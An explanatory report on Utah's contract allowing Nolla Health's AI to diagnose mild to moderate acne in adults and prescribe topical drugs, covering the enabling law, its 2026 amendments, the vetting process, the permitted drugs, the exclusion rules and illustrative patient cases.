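# Utah's agreement with Nolla Health: how a negotiated contract lets an AI prescribe acne medication

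## Nolla Health's acne pilot and the licensing rules it had to get past

Nolla Health's acne pilot is a one-year program in Utah in which an AI system assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and writes their first prescription for a topical drug (one applied to the skin). Diagnosing and prescribing ordinarily require a clinician's license, which Nolla's system does not have. Its permission comes from a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the company and two state bodies. Such an agreement lets one company use one specified AI product for a limited time, under stated conditions, despite a state rule that would impede it.

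Nolla announced the program in a blog post on Monday, October 5, 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). That day, Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), explained the state's wider plans for AI in health care at a news conference, pictured in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla's pilot was one of three new clinical pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions through its health app, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women in pelvic floor physical therapy. Neither of those pilots had begun by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, called the state's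 program controversial and noted that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs with no human review.

Utah had already let AI handle prescriptions, but only ones that a clinician had written first. The startup Doctronic ran the first pilot, for patients with chronic conditions, which drew national coverage in January 2026, including Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions but may not issue new ones or alter a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In April, Legion Health obtained a similar agreement for a narrow set of psychiatric drugs. Its AI could not diagnose or start treatment either, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

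Nolla's AI may both diagnose acne and prescribe drugs for it, which is a larger step than renewing a prescription. At renewal, a physician has already examined the patient, diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug, so the software only has to check that nothing has happened since to make a refill unwise. A patient who opens Nolla's app may never have shown the problem to a clinician. The software has to establish whether the patient has acne, how severe it is, whether a drug is safe for this person and which drug to use. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, there may be no earlier diagnosis from a clinician to reveal the error.

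The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same distinction, classing Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI as refill pilots, and Nolla and Expect Fitness as care pathway pilots. In a care pathway pilot, an AI assesses a new complaint and recommends or starts treatment under a fixed protocol. The Office acknowledges that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one. Nolla describes its pilot as the first in the United States in which a state regulator has authorized an AI to issue initial prescriptions.

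### The company and the two state bodies

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* is a contract between two state bodies and two companies, Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC, which together do business as Nolla Health. The companies must fulfill their obligations under the contract jointly, and its protections cover both.

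Nolla began in Norway. In September 2025, having treated more than 50,000 patients abroad, it opened a US headquarters in New York with $4.5 million in seed funding (Nolla Health, 2025). Utah is only the site of this pilot, although ABC News called Nolla a Utah company. That autumn, Nolla launched an acne app in more than 40 states. Subscribers paid $59 a month for daily AI skin scans and clinician-reviewed treatment plans, Athletech News reported. The company therefore already had experience with acne and skin-image analysis. The Utah pilot adds the prospect of issuing prescriptions without a clinician reviewing them first.

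The Utah Legislature created the Office in May 2024 within the state's Department of Commerce. Its staff study how people use AI, recommend changes to state law and negotiate agreements like Nolla's. The head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign each agreement. For health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which is also part of the Department of Commerce. The Division administers and enforces the licensing laws in Title 58 of the Utah Code, "Occupations and Professions". Its signature matters here because it would otherwise enforce those laws against anyone who practiced medicine without a license.

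The Medical Licensing Board (the Medical Board), which advises the Division on physicians, is not a party to the agreement. Boyd told the Salt Lake City news outlet KSL that members of the board helped develop the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla says practicing physicians and dermatologists outside the company also reviewed the design before the state agreed to it.

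### Who may ordinarily prescribe

Practicing medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a state license, which a person earns through years of education, examinations and clinical training. Licensing also gives the state someone to hold accountable. Patients can complain to the Division about a licensed practitioner's conduct.

Software cannot meet requirements of this sort because it has no degree to verify, no supervised training and no career that a disciplinary ruling could interrupt. Even a program that matched experienced dermatologists case for case would not qualify, since licensing officials check a practitioner's qualifications and have no procedure for testing a product. The Office argues in its FAQ that most of Utah's rules predate the technology, so a rule can keep a helpful product off the market even when the product poses none of the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

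That argument has some force, but it doesn't settle what should replace the missing qualifications. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the earlier Doctronic pilot that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He and other experts want an AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, though he does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing.

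A company can avoid most of the licensing difficulty by keeping a clinician between the software and the patient. In Nolla's ordinary American service, the software scanned the skin and a licensed human reviewed the plan. Under this arrangement, the license holder is responsible for the decision to treat, and the software is an aid. But every patient takes up some of a clinician's time, which Nolla and the state describe as scarce.

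The Utah pilot keeps part of that arrangement, since each prescription still goes to the pharmacy under the license and national provider number of a human physician, known as the prescriber of record. But in the pilot's later stages, that physician doesn't have to look at the case before the prescription goes out. The rule Nolla had to get past is therefore more about who makes the prescribing decision than whose name is on the prescription.

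Utah's agreement can settle questions only under state law, because a state cannot waive federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions under federal drug and device law, including whether an AI tool may issue an initial prescription or whether only licensed human physicians may do so.

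### The patient's route through the app

The service runs through an app called Nolla Derm, open to Utah residents aged 18 and over. A new patient verifies their identity, gives informed consent and fills in a questionnaire on basic health information, medical history and family history. The patient then photographs their face in different lighting for what Nolla calls a "five-angle face scan". The software maps the skin, checks for acne and excess oil and, according to a Bloomberg report that Sunil cites, produces an "acne severity score". The patient then receives a treatment plan and, if the software determines that one is appropriate, a prescription. Nolla says the whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

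Nolla says that the system uses the facial images and structured answers to select a treatment, and that it can select only from pathways approved in advance. Its task is closer to sorting patients among a small number of fixed plans than to the open conversation many people associate with medical chatbots. Patients who have severe or complicated acne, or who need something other than a topical drug, go to a human doctor.

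After receiving a prescription, patients check in weekly through the app. Those who are doing well continue, and those who aren't getting the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians", Zaid Fadul, a physician and Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL. The app also handles refills of the topical drugs. Patients can ask for a licensed physician at any point, day or night, at no extra charge.

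The subscription costs $4.99 a month, which Nolla presents as a discount. That is less than a tenth of what the company charged for its clinician-reviewed service in 2025. An introductory price need not reflect costs, and the pilot begins with more physician review than the older service advertised, so the price difference can't be taken as the saving from removing the clinician.

Nolla's evidence that the software is ready consists mainly of two figures, both from the company itself. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The 96% figure shows that clinicians would have made much the same choices, but it doesn't show whether patients' skin improved. High agreement is also easier to reach when there are few treatments to choose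 from and hard cases go elsewhere. The pilot is limited in both ways, so the figure is still relevant to the job the software will do.

The choice of acne follows the same reasoning. Nolla calls acne "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", and Fadul noted that topical drugs treat it quite well. Fadul also argued that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Boyd argued for the pilot on broader grounds, citing Utah's shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices.

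Fadul hopes to expand the service to patients as young as 13 and to conditions such as urinary tract infections and influenza, and Nolla is exploring birth control. The current contract allows none of this, because it bars Nolla from using its permission for any service outside the agreed proposal. Changing that proposal requires written approval signed by every party.

### Whether the pilot has begun

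Under Section 2 of the agreement, the twelve months begin on a "Commencement Date" rather than at signing. That date arrives once Nolla has made the AI available to customers and given the Office written notice that it has done so. The looser licensing rules take effect on the same date, so any prescription the AI issued on its own before then would have fallen under the ordinary rules.

Unlike Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) starts the twelve-month term on the day the parties sign. The Office dates the Doctronic pilot from October 2025, but Axios reported that officials launched it in December, so roughly two months of the one-year trial seem to have passed before the AI renewed any prescriptions. Nolla's clause avoids this loss, but an outsider cannot tell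 from the signature page when the pilot starts.

The best-supported start date is October 5, 2026. KSL reported the following evening that the pilot had begun that Monday and that AI was "now prescribing" for some patients. ASCO AI in Oncology gives an end date of October 5, 2027, which fits a twelve-month term starting on the day of the announcement. The same article says the pilot launched in September, which is hard to reconcile with that end date, though the parties may have signed then. Neither outlet mentions the written notice, so the start date is inferred from press accounts of the launch and by counting back twelve months from the reported end date.

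"Now prescribing" also overstates what the AI could do in the first weeks. For the first 100 patients, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve each prescription before it is issued. The AI only drafts prescriptions at this stage, much as in Nolla's older service, but with a second physician reviewing them. According to the company's post, as quoted by ABC News, this stage lasts at least four weeks and the next at least eight. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician checks them afterward. The state must approve each change of stage in writing. Counting from October 5, the earliest the AI could have begun prescribing without a physician's prior approval was November 2, and the earliest the lightest level of review can begin is December 28, 2026.

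## What a regulatory mitigation agreement is and how it differs from a license

Nolla's contract is authorized by Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), chapter 13-72 of the Utah Code. Section 101 defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as one between a participant, the Office, and a relevant agency or governmental entity. The agreement must permit the participant to use an AI technology "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". It must also do at least one of three things: set a cure period, which gives a company time to correct a violation before the state penalizes it; reduce civil fines; or set other terms that address the technology's known problems, such as reporting requirements and safeguards.

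The permission belongs to a participant, which the act defines as a person (in law, this includes a company) seeking or holding an agreement. The act covers any computer system, application or other product that incorporates AI, which it defines as a machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. A tax program would qualify, as would a dermatology app. Each contract narrows what is permitted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted Nolla relief from state rules "solely as outlined in the Proposal", the company's final description of its product and safety protocol.

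The word "might" in the definition helps companies because an applicant has to show only that a rule could get in the way of its product, not that the rule forbids it. Nolla hardly needed this leeway, since diagnosing and prescribing without a license is plainly a problem under Utah law. It matters more when neither the company nor the regulator is sure whether a licensed profession's rules apply to a product.

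Section 401 adds requirements to the definition, which alone would allow an agreement consisting only of a permission and a lower fine. Every agreement must specify limits on the scope of use, the safeguards, the relief, any disclosures the company owes consumers, and the reporting the Office needs for its audits. Both the Office and the head of the relevant agency, which for Nolla is the Division, must sign.

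### The five eligibility tests

Under section 402, a company must show the Office that it meets five conditions:

- It has the technical expertise and capability to develop, implement and use the technology responsibly, or to supervise its use.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during testing.
- The technology offers potential substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the identified risks of relaxed enforcement.
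- It has an effective plan to monitor and minimize the identified risks.
- Risk assessments support the scale, scope and duration of the proposed testing.

Three of these conditions concern the company rather than the software. Only the condition on benefits requires weighing the product's merits, and it is lenient, since it asks only for "potential" benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. The act doesn't require a clinical trial or a comparison with human doctors. An applicant for a medical license, by contrast, must already have completed the training and passed the examinations.

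The entry test is lenient because the act places these agreements within a "learning laboratory", a research program meant to study AI's risks and benefits and to inform state regulation. If companies had to prove their products safe and effective beforehand, the program would exclude many of the products it exists to study. But safety then depends heavily on the limits and monitoring in each contract, because the entry test will not by itself keep out a product that turns out to work badly.

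Nolla's contract also turns some of the entry conditions into continuing duties. Unless the Office decides otherwise in writing, the company must have the expertise, money and capability to run the service responsibly. Its monitoring plan must cover potential risks as well as identified ones, making it broader than the plan the act requires of applicants.

### ElizaChat and the first agreement

Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored S.B. 149, the 2024 law that created this system. The Office opened that July, according to Government Technology's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient*, and announced its first regulatory mitigation agreement on December 2.

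The first participant was ElizaChat, a Utah company developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals. Some of those conversations might amount to mental health therapy, which requires a state license. The agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct any case in which the app inadvertently provided therapy, TechBuzz News (2024) reported. In exchange, the company had to maintain a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults, and to connect users with licensed therapists if the app did provide therapy. It planned to start with a group of trusted testers that included the Office. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes a gradual rollout in participating school districts after that.

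ElizaChat and Nolla both signed regulatory mitigation agreements, but for different reasons. ElizaChat wanted a cure period, or time to fix the mistake, in case its software did licensed work by accident. Nolla needs permission because its software is meant to do licensed work for every eligible patient. A cure period would be useless to Nolla, since the company could correct the violation only by ending the service.

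### What the Legislature changed in 2026

The Legislature rewrote the chapter in 2026 through H.B. 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*, which Representative Paul Cutler sponsored with Cullimore. The bill took effect on May 6. The current Code attributes the amended sections to Chapter 127 of the 2026 session laws, and their text matches H.B. 320, so Chapter 127 and H.B. 320 are the same law. The original 2024 act was Chapter 186.

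| Subject | 2024 law | Law since May 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the relief | Terms on restitution to users, cure periods, reduced fines, and other tailored terms | Permission to use AI despite a law or rule, with cure periods, reduced fines or other tailored terms |
| Types of agreement | Regulatory mitigation | Regulatory mitigation or joint interpretation |
| State signatories | The Office and relevant agencies | The Office and the heads of relevant agencies or governmental entities, including courts, public education institutions and local governments |
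| Limits on scope | Had to include the number and types of users and geographic limits | May include them |
| Other required contents | Safeguards and relief | Safeguards, relief, consumer disclosures and reporting for audits |
| Extensions | One, of 12 months | Up to two, of 12 months each |

The new definition of regulatory mitigation suits Nolla's case much better than the old one because its first element is permission to do what a rule would otherwise impede. The Legislature's 2024 definition was a set of terms about restitution, cure periods and fines, followed by a catch-all for other terms tailored to the technology. Nolla also has clearer statutory footing than Doctronic, because its contract cites the provision on agreements by its new number, section 13-72-401, while the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) cites the old number, 13-72-302.

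The Utah Code's *Program extension* (2024) section limited a company to two years of operation. The extra extension raises that limit to three years, if the Office agrees each time. An initial demonstration period, the law's term for the time the relief is in force, still cannot exceed 12 months.

H.B. 320 also changed how the Office chooses companies. The 2024 law required the Office to consider how relevant an applicant's technology was to its "learning agenda", the list of AI questions it had decided to study. The amendments removed that requirement and the Office's duty to work with participants on benchmarks and assess the outcomes of participation. The Legislature also changed the aim of encouraging AI "development" in the state to encouraging "responsible deployment". These edits shift the program somewhat from a research exercise toward a route to market, although research remains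 its stated purpose and the Office must still report its findings to a legislative committee every year.

### Why it is not a license

A professional license covers a whole field of work, so a dermatologist can treat both acne and eczema, an inflammatory skin condition, under the same license. Nolla's agreement covers only what is in the Proposal, which does not include eczema. Even if the company's image software recognized eczema as well as it does acne, an AI prescription for eczema would fall under the ordinary licensing laws and breach the agreement. The state could then remove Nolla from the program immediately and pursue any applicable civil or criminal penalties.

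Nolla could still sell an eczema service in which a licensed clinician made the decisions, because that service would need no regulatory relief. To let the AI make those decisions, Nolla would need a signed amendment or a new agreement. The act sets no separate review for amendments, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects any future proposal for new prescriptions to include fixed, rules-based guardrails that restrict the AI to low-risk care.

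The difference is clearer when the state wants to end the arrangement. American courts generally treat a professional license as property, so a state must follow due process to revoke one, which normally means giving the holder notice and a hearing. Utah's act seems designed to keep that protection from applying to these agreements. The Office may terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company "does not have an expectation of a property right or license" in taking part.

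The act therefore offers little support to a company that demands a hearing after its removal. The Office's rules might not offer much either, because H.B. 320 deleted the 2024 law's requirement that the Office adopt criteria for removing participants. The company could perhaps still sue over its contract, or argue that the state had acted for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing its speech, since a state statute cannot authorize that. But it could not insist on the protections a doctor would receive. Nolla's prescriber of record keeps those protections because that physician holds an ordinary license.

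The state has an interest in being able to stop an experiment quickly. But this creates a risk for companies, which must invest in a service that the state can end without giving a reason, and to a lesser extent for patients who come to rely on it.

The legal difference between an agreement and a license doesn't resolve the concern that the software is doing a doctor's job. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article about Doctronic by the law firm Dinsmore, puts first among the legal concerns that the system was practicing medicine by making clinical judgments and prescribing. The Office's answer is that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession", which correctly describes the contract. For a patient whose prescription no physician has yet seen, the practical difference is in the limits on the software and its supervision.

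### Other kinds of permission

If the Legislature amended the licensing law to allow software like Nolla's, any company with such software could use it. Nolla's agreement covers only Nolla. A rival with identical software would need its own agreement, and meeting the five eligibility conditions would not guarantee one, because under the act, the Office "may" grant relief but does not have to.

This makes some sense because safety depends on the company as well as the software. Identical programs pose the same risk of a wrong diagnosis, but even a good program can harm patients if nobody staffs the telehealth line or reads the error reports. Most of the eligibility conditions concern the company's ability to do that sort of work. The first company to sign still gains a head start over its competitors, though publication reduces that advantage a little, because the Office posts the final proposal,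 without its confidential parts, for anyone to read.

Only the Legislature, or the responsible agency through formal rulemaking, can rewrite a rule. The Office's agreements are supposed to supply evidence for that decision. Boyd told KSL that the state can let a company depart from the normal regulations "for a little while" and assess whether the new model could be beneficial.

H.B. 320 introduced a milder instrument, the joint interpretation agreement, for companies that mainly need to know how an existing law applies to their AI technology. The Office, the company and the relevant agency or governmental entity clarify this in the agreement. For example, the maker of an app that only explained the differences between acne creams might be unsure whether the app was practicing medicine. If the Division agreed that it wasn't, a joint interpretation agreement could record that conclusion, and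 the company would need no relief from the rule. This would not have helped Nolla, because its AI selects a prescription drug for a particular patient. Joint interpretation agreements have the same eligibility conditions and time limits as mitigation agreements.

Clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is another separate matter. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software, under federal law, and Nolla must obtain any federal permits its service needs. Sara Gerke, the Illinois law professor, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's pilot is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review before going on the market, and whether it received FDA permission before the pilot began. The state agreement settles none of these questions. However, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of AI Policy's list of questions for applicants, lists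 FDA clearance, academic literature and earlier testing as examples of evidence that a product works.

Finally, under the act, signing an agreement does not amount to "endorsement or approval from the state", and Nolla's contract repeats this. The company may publicize the pilot and make factual statements about it, but may not imply in advertising that Utah endorses the product.

The contract makes this distinction clear, but almost all other descriptions of the agreement blur it. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla had received "regulatory approval". The Office's own FAQ refers to "Utah-approved pilots". Boyd called the pilot "a significant step forward" for access to health care. These descriptions don't change the legal position, and Boyd may well have meant to praise the experiment rather than the software. But ordinary patients, whom the disclaimer is supposed to inform, would have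 trouble telling such language from an endorsement.

### From first conversation to signature

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for companies in health care:

1. The Office and the company hold an informal conversation about the product and the rules that may affect it.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages, which the Office reviews internally.
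3. The Office and the company meet to discuss the short proposal, and the Office brings in representatives of the relevant agencies.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, usually of 20 to 50 pages, on the product's clinical scope, technical basis, rollout and risk management. The Office reviews it and then passes it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.
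5. The Office discusses the reviewers' findings with the company and may ask for revisions.
6. The company demonstrates the product or provides a test version so that the Office can look for ways to make it fail, a practice known as red-teaming. It also hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy.
7. The Office and the company negotiate the contract. They finalize Schedule A, which lists the relief, and Schedule B, which contains the extended proposal.
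8. The parties sign, and the agreement takes effect at once or on a later date.

In the short proposal, the company has to argue for relief. The Office asks which Utah statutes are "causing friction" and whether the company wants a waiver, a cure period or a clear interpretation. It also asks whether vulnerable people, such as minors or pregnant patients, could use the product, and how the company would return to an earlier phase if performance fell or patients were harmed.

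The Office bases its decision mainly on the extended proposal. It scores the proposal against a published list of questions but doesn't insist on a satisfactory answer to each one. It will generally accept a concrete commitment to add a feature or safeguard later, and it will consider an argument that a given safeguard is infeasible or wouldn't work. A company can therefore sign an agreement before it has built everything it has promised. This is reasonable for a young product, provided that someone checks that the company has kept its promises before the AI begins to act without prior review.

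Companies may also propose their own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the regulating agency, advised by the clinical reviewers, must approve them before signing.

### The clinical vetting

For clinical products, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes another four-step process, which overlaps with the review of the extended proposal. The Office first examines what the AI would do, what relief the company wants from the Division, and how much clinical risk is involved. The proposal then goes to independent experts who practice or have practiced in the field, and to the Office's Clinical AI Advisory Network, a group of local and national clinical leaders. They assess the supporting evidence, the risks to patients and the proposed safeguards.

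In the third step, the Office presents the proposal to the Medical Board's AI working group and any other relevant licensing boards for comment. The Medical Board formed this group in 2026, the same year that 11 of the Board's 14 members signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The company then revises its proposal in response to the comments, which can change which patients are eligible, which decisions the AI may make, when it must pass an emergency to a human, and which drugs are on its list. Most applicants go through several rounds.

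Little of this is a legal requirement. The act requires the Office to consult relevant agencies and governmental entities about an agreement's terms, but says only that it "may" consult outside experts when it evaluates an application. The act doesn't mention an advisory network or a working group. The Medical Board's group can comment on a proposal, but the head of the Division holds the power to refuse a signature. A future director of the Office could shorten the clinical review without a change in the law.

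The Office says it used this four-step process for the care pathway pilots, the category that includes Nolla. Nolla's account is consistent with that. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company said it worked with the Office and the Medical Board before the launch, and that practicing physicians, dermatologists, other stakeholders and members of the state government reviewed the design. The Office also plans to have approved third-party evaluators carry out clinical and technical vetting, but Nolla probably did not go through this step, because the Office describes it as one for new proposals "moving forward".

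The accounts say much less about what the review changed. Neither the Office's FAQ nor the reports from ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL name the outside reviewers, say how many rounds of revision Nolla went through or identify a safeguard that a reviewer added. The pilot excludes minors, severe acne and oral drugs. Reviewers can demand limits like these, but Nolla may have proposed some of them itself. Fadul told KSL that the company chose acne because topical drugs work well on it, which suggests that Nolla planned from the beginning to prescribe only those drugs.

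## What the AI may diagnose and prescribe

Nolla's AI may diagnose only acne and treat it only with topical drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the drugs must be on a pre-approved list and the acne must be "low-acuity", meaning it needs no urgent or intensive care. Patients must be adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne.

Within those limits, the AI may assess a complaint that no clinician has seen, grade its severity and write the first prescription. The app also handles refills. It is less clear who may change a treatment. Fadul, Nolla's medical advisor, told KSL that patients who aren't getting results move to a clinician, which suggests that a human decides what to try next. But if tretinoin cleared a patient's skin but also stung, a dermatologist might switch the patient to azelaic acid. Both drugs are permitted, but neither Fadul's account nor the Office's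 FAQ makes clear whether the AI may make that switch itself.

### The permitted and forbidden drugs

The Office names three topical drugs the AI may prescribe: tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It introduces them with "such as", so the full list may be longer. The contract ties Nolla to its proposal in Schedule B, so the AI may prescribe only drugs included in that document.

Tretinoin unblocks pores, clindamycin stops bacteria from growing, and azelaic acid does some of both, according to *Acne Treatment Online*, a product page from the telehealth company Nurx. The online clinic Amazon One Medical also offers four topical treatments that the Office's FAQ doesn't mention: adapalene, tazarotene, erythromycin and benzoyl peroxide. Benzoyl peroxide is the most important omission because dermatologists usually pair it with clindamycin to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to the antibiotic.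 Pharmacies sell it without a prescription, so Nolla could recommend it even if it isn't on the list.

| Drugs | May the AI prescribe them? | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Topical tretinoin | Yes | Irritation, dryness and sensitivity to the sun; doctors usually avoid it in pregnancy |
| Topical clindamycin | Yes | Irritation; resistant bacteria after long use |
| Topical azelaic acid | Yes | Stinging and dryness |
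| Oral antibiotics, such as doxycycline | No | Stomach upset, sensitivity to the sun, resistant bacteria |
| Oral hormonal drugs, such as birth control pills and spironolactone | No | Blood clots from some pills; high potassium and possible harm to a fetus from spironolactone |
| Isotretinoin | No | Birth defects and possible mood disorders |
| Controlled substances | No | Dependence and misuse |

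Topical drugs carry less risk mainly because little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Their usual side effects are on the skin and fade once the patient stops using them. Oral drugs act on the whole body, and choosing one safely can require blood tests or a closer look at the patient's history. This fits the Office's general approach of being less willing to test an AI where a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo.

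Isotretinoin is the clearest case for exclusion. It can treat deep, painful acne that other drugs don't clear, but it can cause serious birth defects. US prescribers must therefore work within iPLEDGE, a safety program meant to prevent fetal exposure, as Pharmacy Times' *FDA Rolls Back Some Requirements for Isotretinoin-Containing Treatments for Acne* explains. The ban on controlled substances, by contrast, has no practical effect on Nolla, because doctors don't use them to treat acne.

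The Office's wording leaves two small gaps. It bars "isotretinoin (Accutane)", but Accutane was a brand of capsule, and isotretinoin also comes in a topical form. One telehealth company began selling a topical version in June, according to Dermatology Times' *Clear Health Launches Topical Isotretinoin Acne Treatment Without iPLEDGE Requirements* (2026). The wording also bars only oral hormonal drugs, which leaves out clascoterone, a cream that blocks the effect of certain hormones on the skin. Neither gap would let the AI prescribe a drug that isn't on the approved list.

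### The hard stops

Some patients are off limits to the AI even if they want only a permitted cream. The Office requires the software to block a patient, or pass the case to a human, if the patient:

- is under 18;
- has severe or nodulocystic acne, the kind with deep lumps or cysts;
- is pregnant or breastfeeding;
- has a known contraindication, meaning a reason, such as an allergy, why a drug would be unsafe for that person; or
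- has organ impairment (the Office doesn't say which organs or how serious the impairment must be).

In all its prescribing pilots, the Office also requires a handover when a condition seems to be getting worse, when a patient's identity or records don't match, or when any other safety concern arises.

The identity check can confirm a patient's age, and the photographs can show how severe the acne is. The other hard stops depend largely on the patient's questionnaire answers. A woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will answer that she isn't, so her answer won't trigger the hard stop. A doctor on a video call would face the same problem but might notice an uncertain answer and ask more.

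For some patients, the hard stops are stricter than ordinary medical practice. Doctors generally consider azelaic acid acceptable in pregnancy, so a pregnant patient with mild acne could well get it from a dermatologist. Nolla's AI has to turn her away or refer her. A blanket rule is easier to test than one that varies by drug, and it has little downside if she can reach a clinician through the app.

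### The severity scale and its odd cut-off

The Office defines severe acne by a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment (IGA), a scale that dermatologists use mainly in drug trials. The investigator looks at the face as a whole and picks the grade that fits best. Versions differ slightly, but a common one has these five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|
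| 0 | Clear | No acne |
| 1 | Almost clear | A few blackheads or whiteheads and at most one small pimple |
| 2 | Mild | Some blackheads or whiteheads and a few pimples, but no nodules (deep lumps) |
| 3 | Moderate | Many blackheads or whiteheads, some pimples and at most one small nodule |
| 4 | Severe | Many blackheads, whiteheads and pimples, and a few nodules |

An investigator using this scale can't give a score of 3.5, so for human graders a cut-off of "above 3.5" excludes only grade 4. The Office could have written "grade 4" instead.

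The decimal makes more sense if software produces the score. Nolla's app calculates an "acne severity score", though Sunil doesn't say whether it uses the IGA scale. If it does, the cut-off would work much like rounding to the nearest grade, so a patient at 3.4 would count as moderate and one at 3.6 as severe. A patient at exactly 3.5 would still qualify.

A decimal grade has no standard meaning. A score of 3.4 might describe acne at the worse end of moderate, or it might be an average that hides the software's uncertainty. If the software put the chance of moderate acne (grade 3) at 60% and of severe acne (grade 4) at 40%, the average would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. That patient would pass, despite a 40% chance of having acne that the AI isn't allowed to treat. The likely harm is undertreatment, since severe acne can leave permanent scars while a patient waits for a cream to work. A separate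 limit on the software's uncertainty would address this, but the Office's FAQ doesn't mention one.

The Office puts "severe or nodulocystic" acne under the same cut-off, yet a patient with one small nodule can still be at grade 3. That patient would qualify by score but might be rejected if the software treated any nodule as a reason to stop.

The Office expects the guardrails on AI prescribing to be "deterministic", meaning that the same facts always produce the same result. The 3.5 cut-off meets that standard, but the score is probably an estimate from photographs, so the cut-off is only as reliable as the image software.

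### Four invented patients

Four invented patients illustrate how these limits work.

Anna is 26 and has moderate acne on her cheeks. She takes no other drugs, has no relevant illness and isn't pregnant. The AI may diagnose her acne and choose a permitted topical drug, but two physicians must approve the prescription if she is among the first 100 patients. The app photographs only her face, so it would miss deep nodules on her back that might call for an oral drug. She might also become pregnant while using tretinoin. The app could ask about this at each weekly check-in, but the published rules don't require it to.

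Ben is 17 and has the same acne as Anna. He is ineligible even if he turns 18 next week, and the Office makes no exception for a parent's consent. Doctors routinely prescribe topical acne treatments to teenagers, and a licensed clinician could treat Ben under the ordinary rules. But the Office says only that the system "blocks or escalates" ineligible patients, so it is unclear whether the app would refer Ben to one of Nolla's clinicians or turn him away.

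Claire, 31, asks for doxycycline, an oral antibiotic that cleared her skin some years ago. The AI may not order it, so her request goes to a clinician. It is unclear whether the AI may suggest a cream first. That could be good care, because doctors often start with topical treatment for mild acne, but it would be less helpful if Claire had already tried several creams without success. She can insist on seeing a clinician either way. If that clinician prescribed doxycycline, the AI couldn't renew it later, because the ban covers ordering any oral drug.

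Daniel is 45 and has redness and bumps across his nose and cheeks, but no blackheads. He may have rosacea, a long-term skin condition that can look like acne. If the AI recognizes this, it must stop, because it may diagnose and treat only acne. It must also hand over any case in which it cannot "confidently select a treatment", according to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), a Ground News summary reposted on the forum Free Republic. A forum post is a weak source, but this requirement fits the Office's general rule that an AI stops when a case is beyond what it may do. Neither the post nor the Office's FAQ says how confident the AI must be.

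The worst outcome for Daniel would be for the AI to confidently mistake his rosacea for acne. None of the five hard stops would prevent this, because a healthy adult with moderate rosacea doesn't trigger any of them. Tretinoin would probably irritate his skin, and the lack of progress should then bring him to a clinician. Azelaic acid is a standard treatment for both rosacea and acne, so it might help him, and nobody might notice the error. Daniel would come to little harm, but the pilot could record a wrong diagnosis as a success.

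### Starting a treatment and renewing one

In the refill pilots, the AI decides much less, but the drugs are often more dangerous. Doctronic's AI may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Office has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The refill pilots' approved lists range from about 20 to about 200 drugs.

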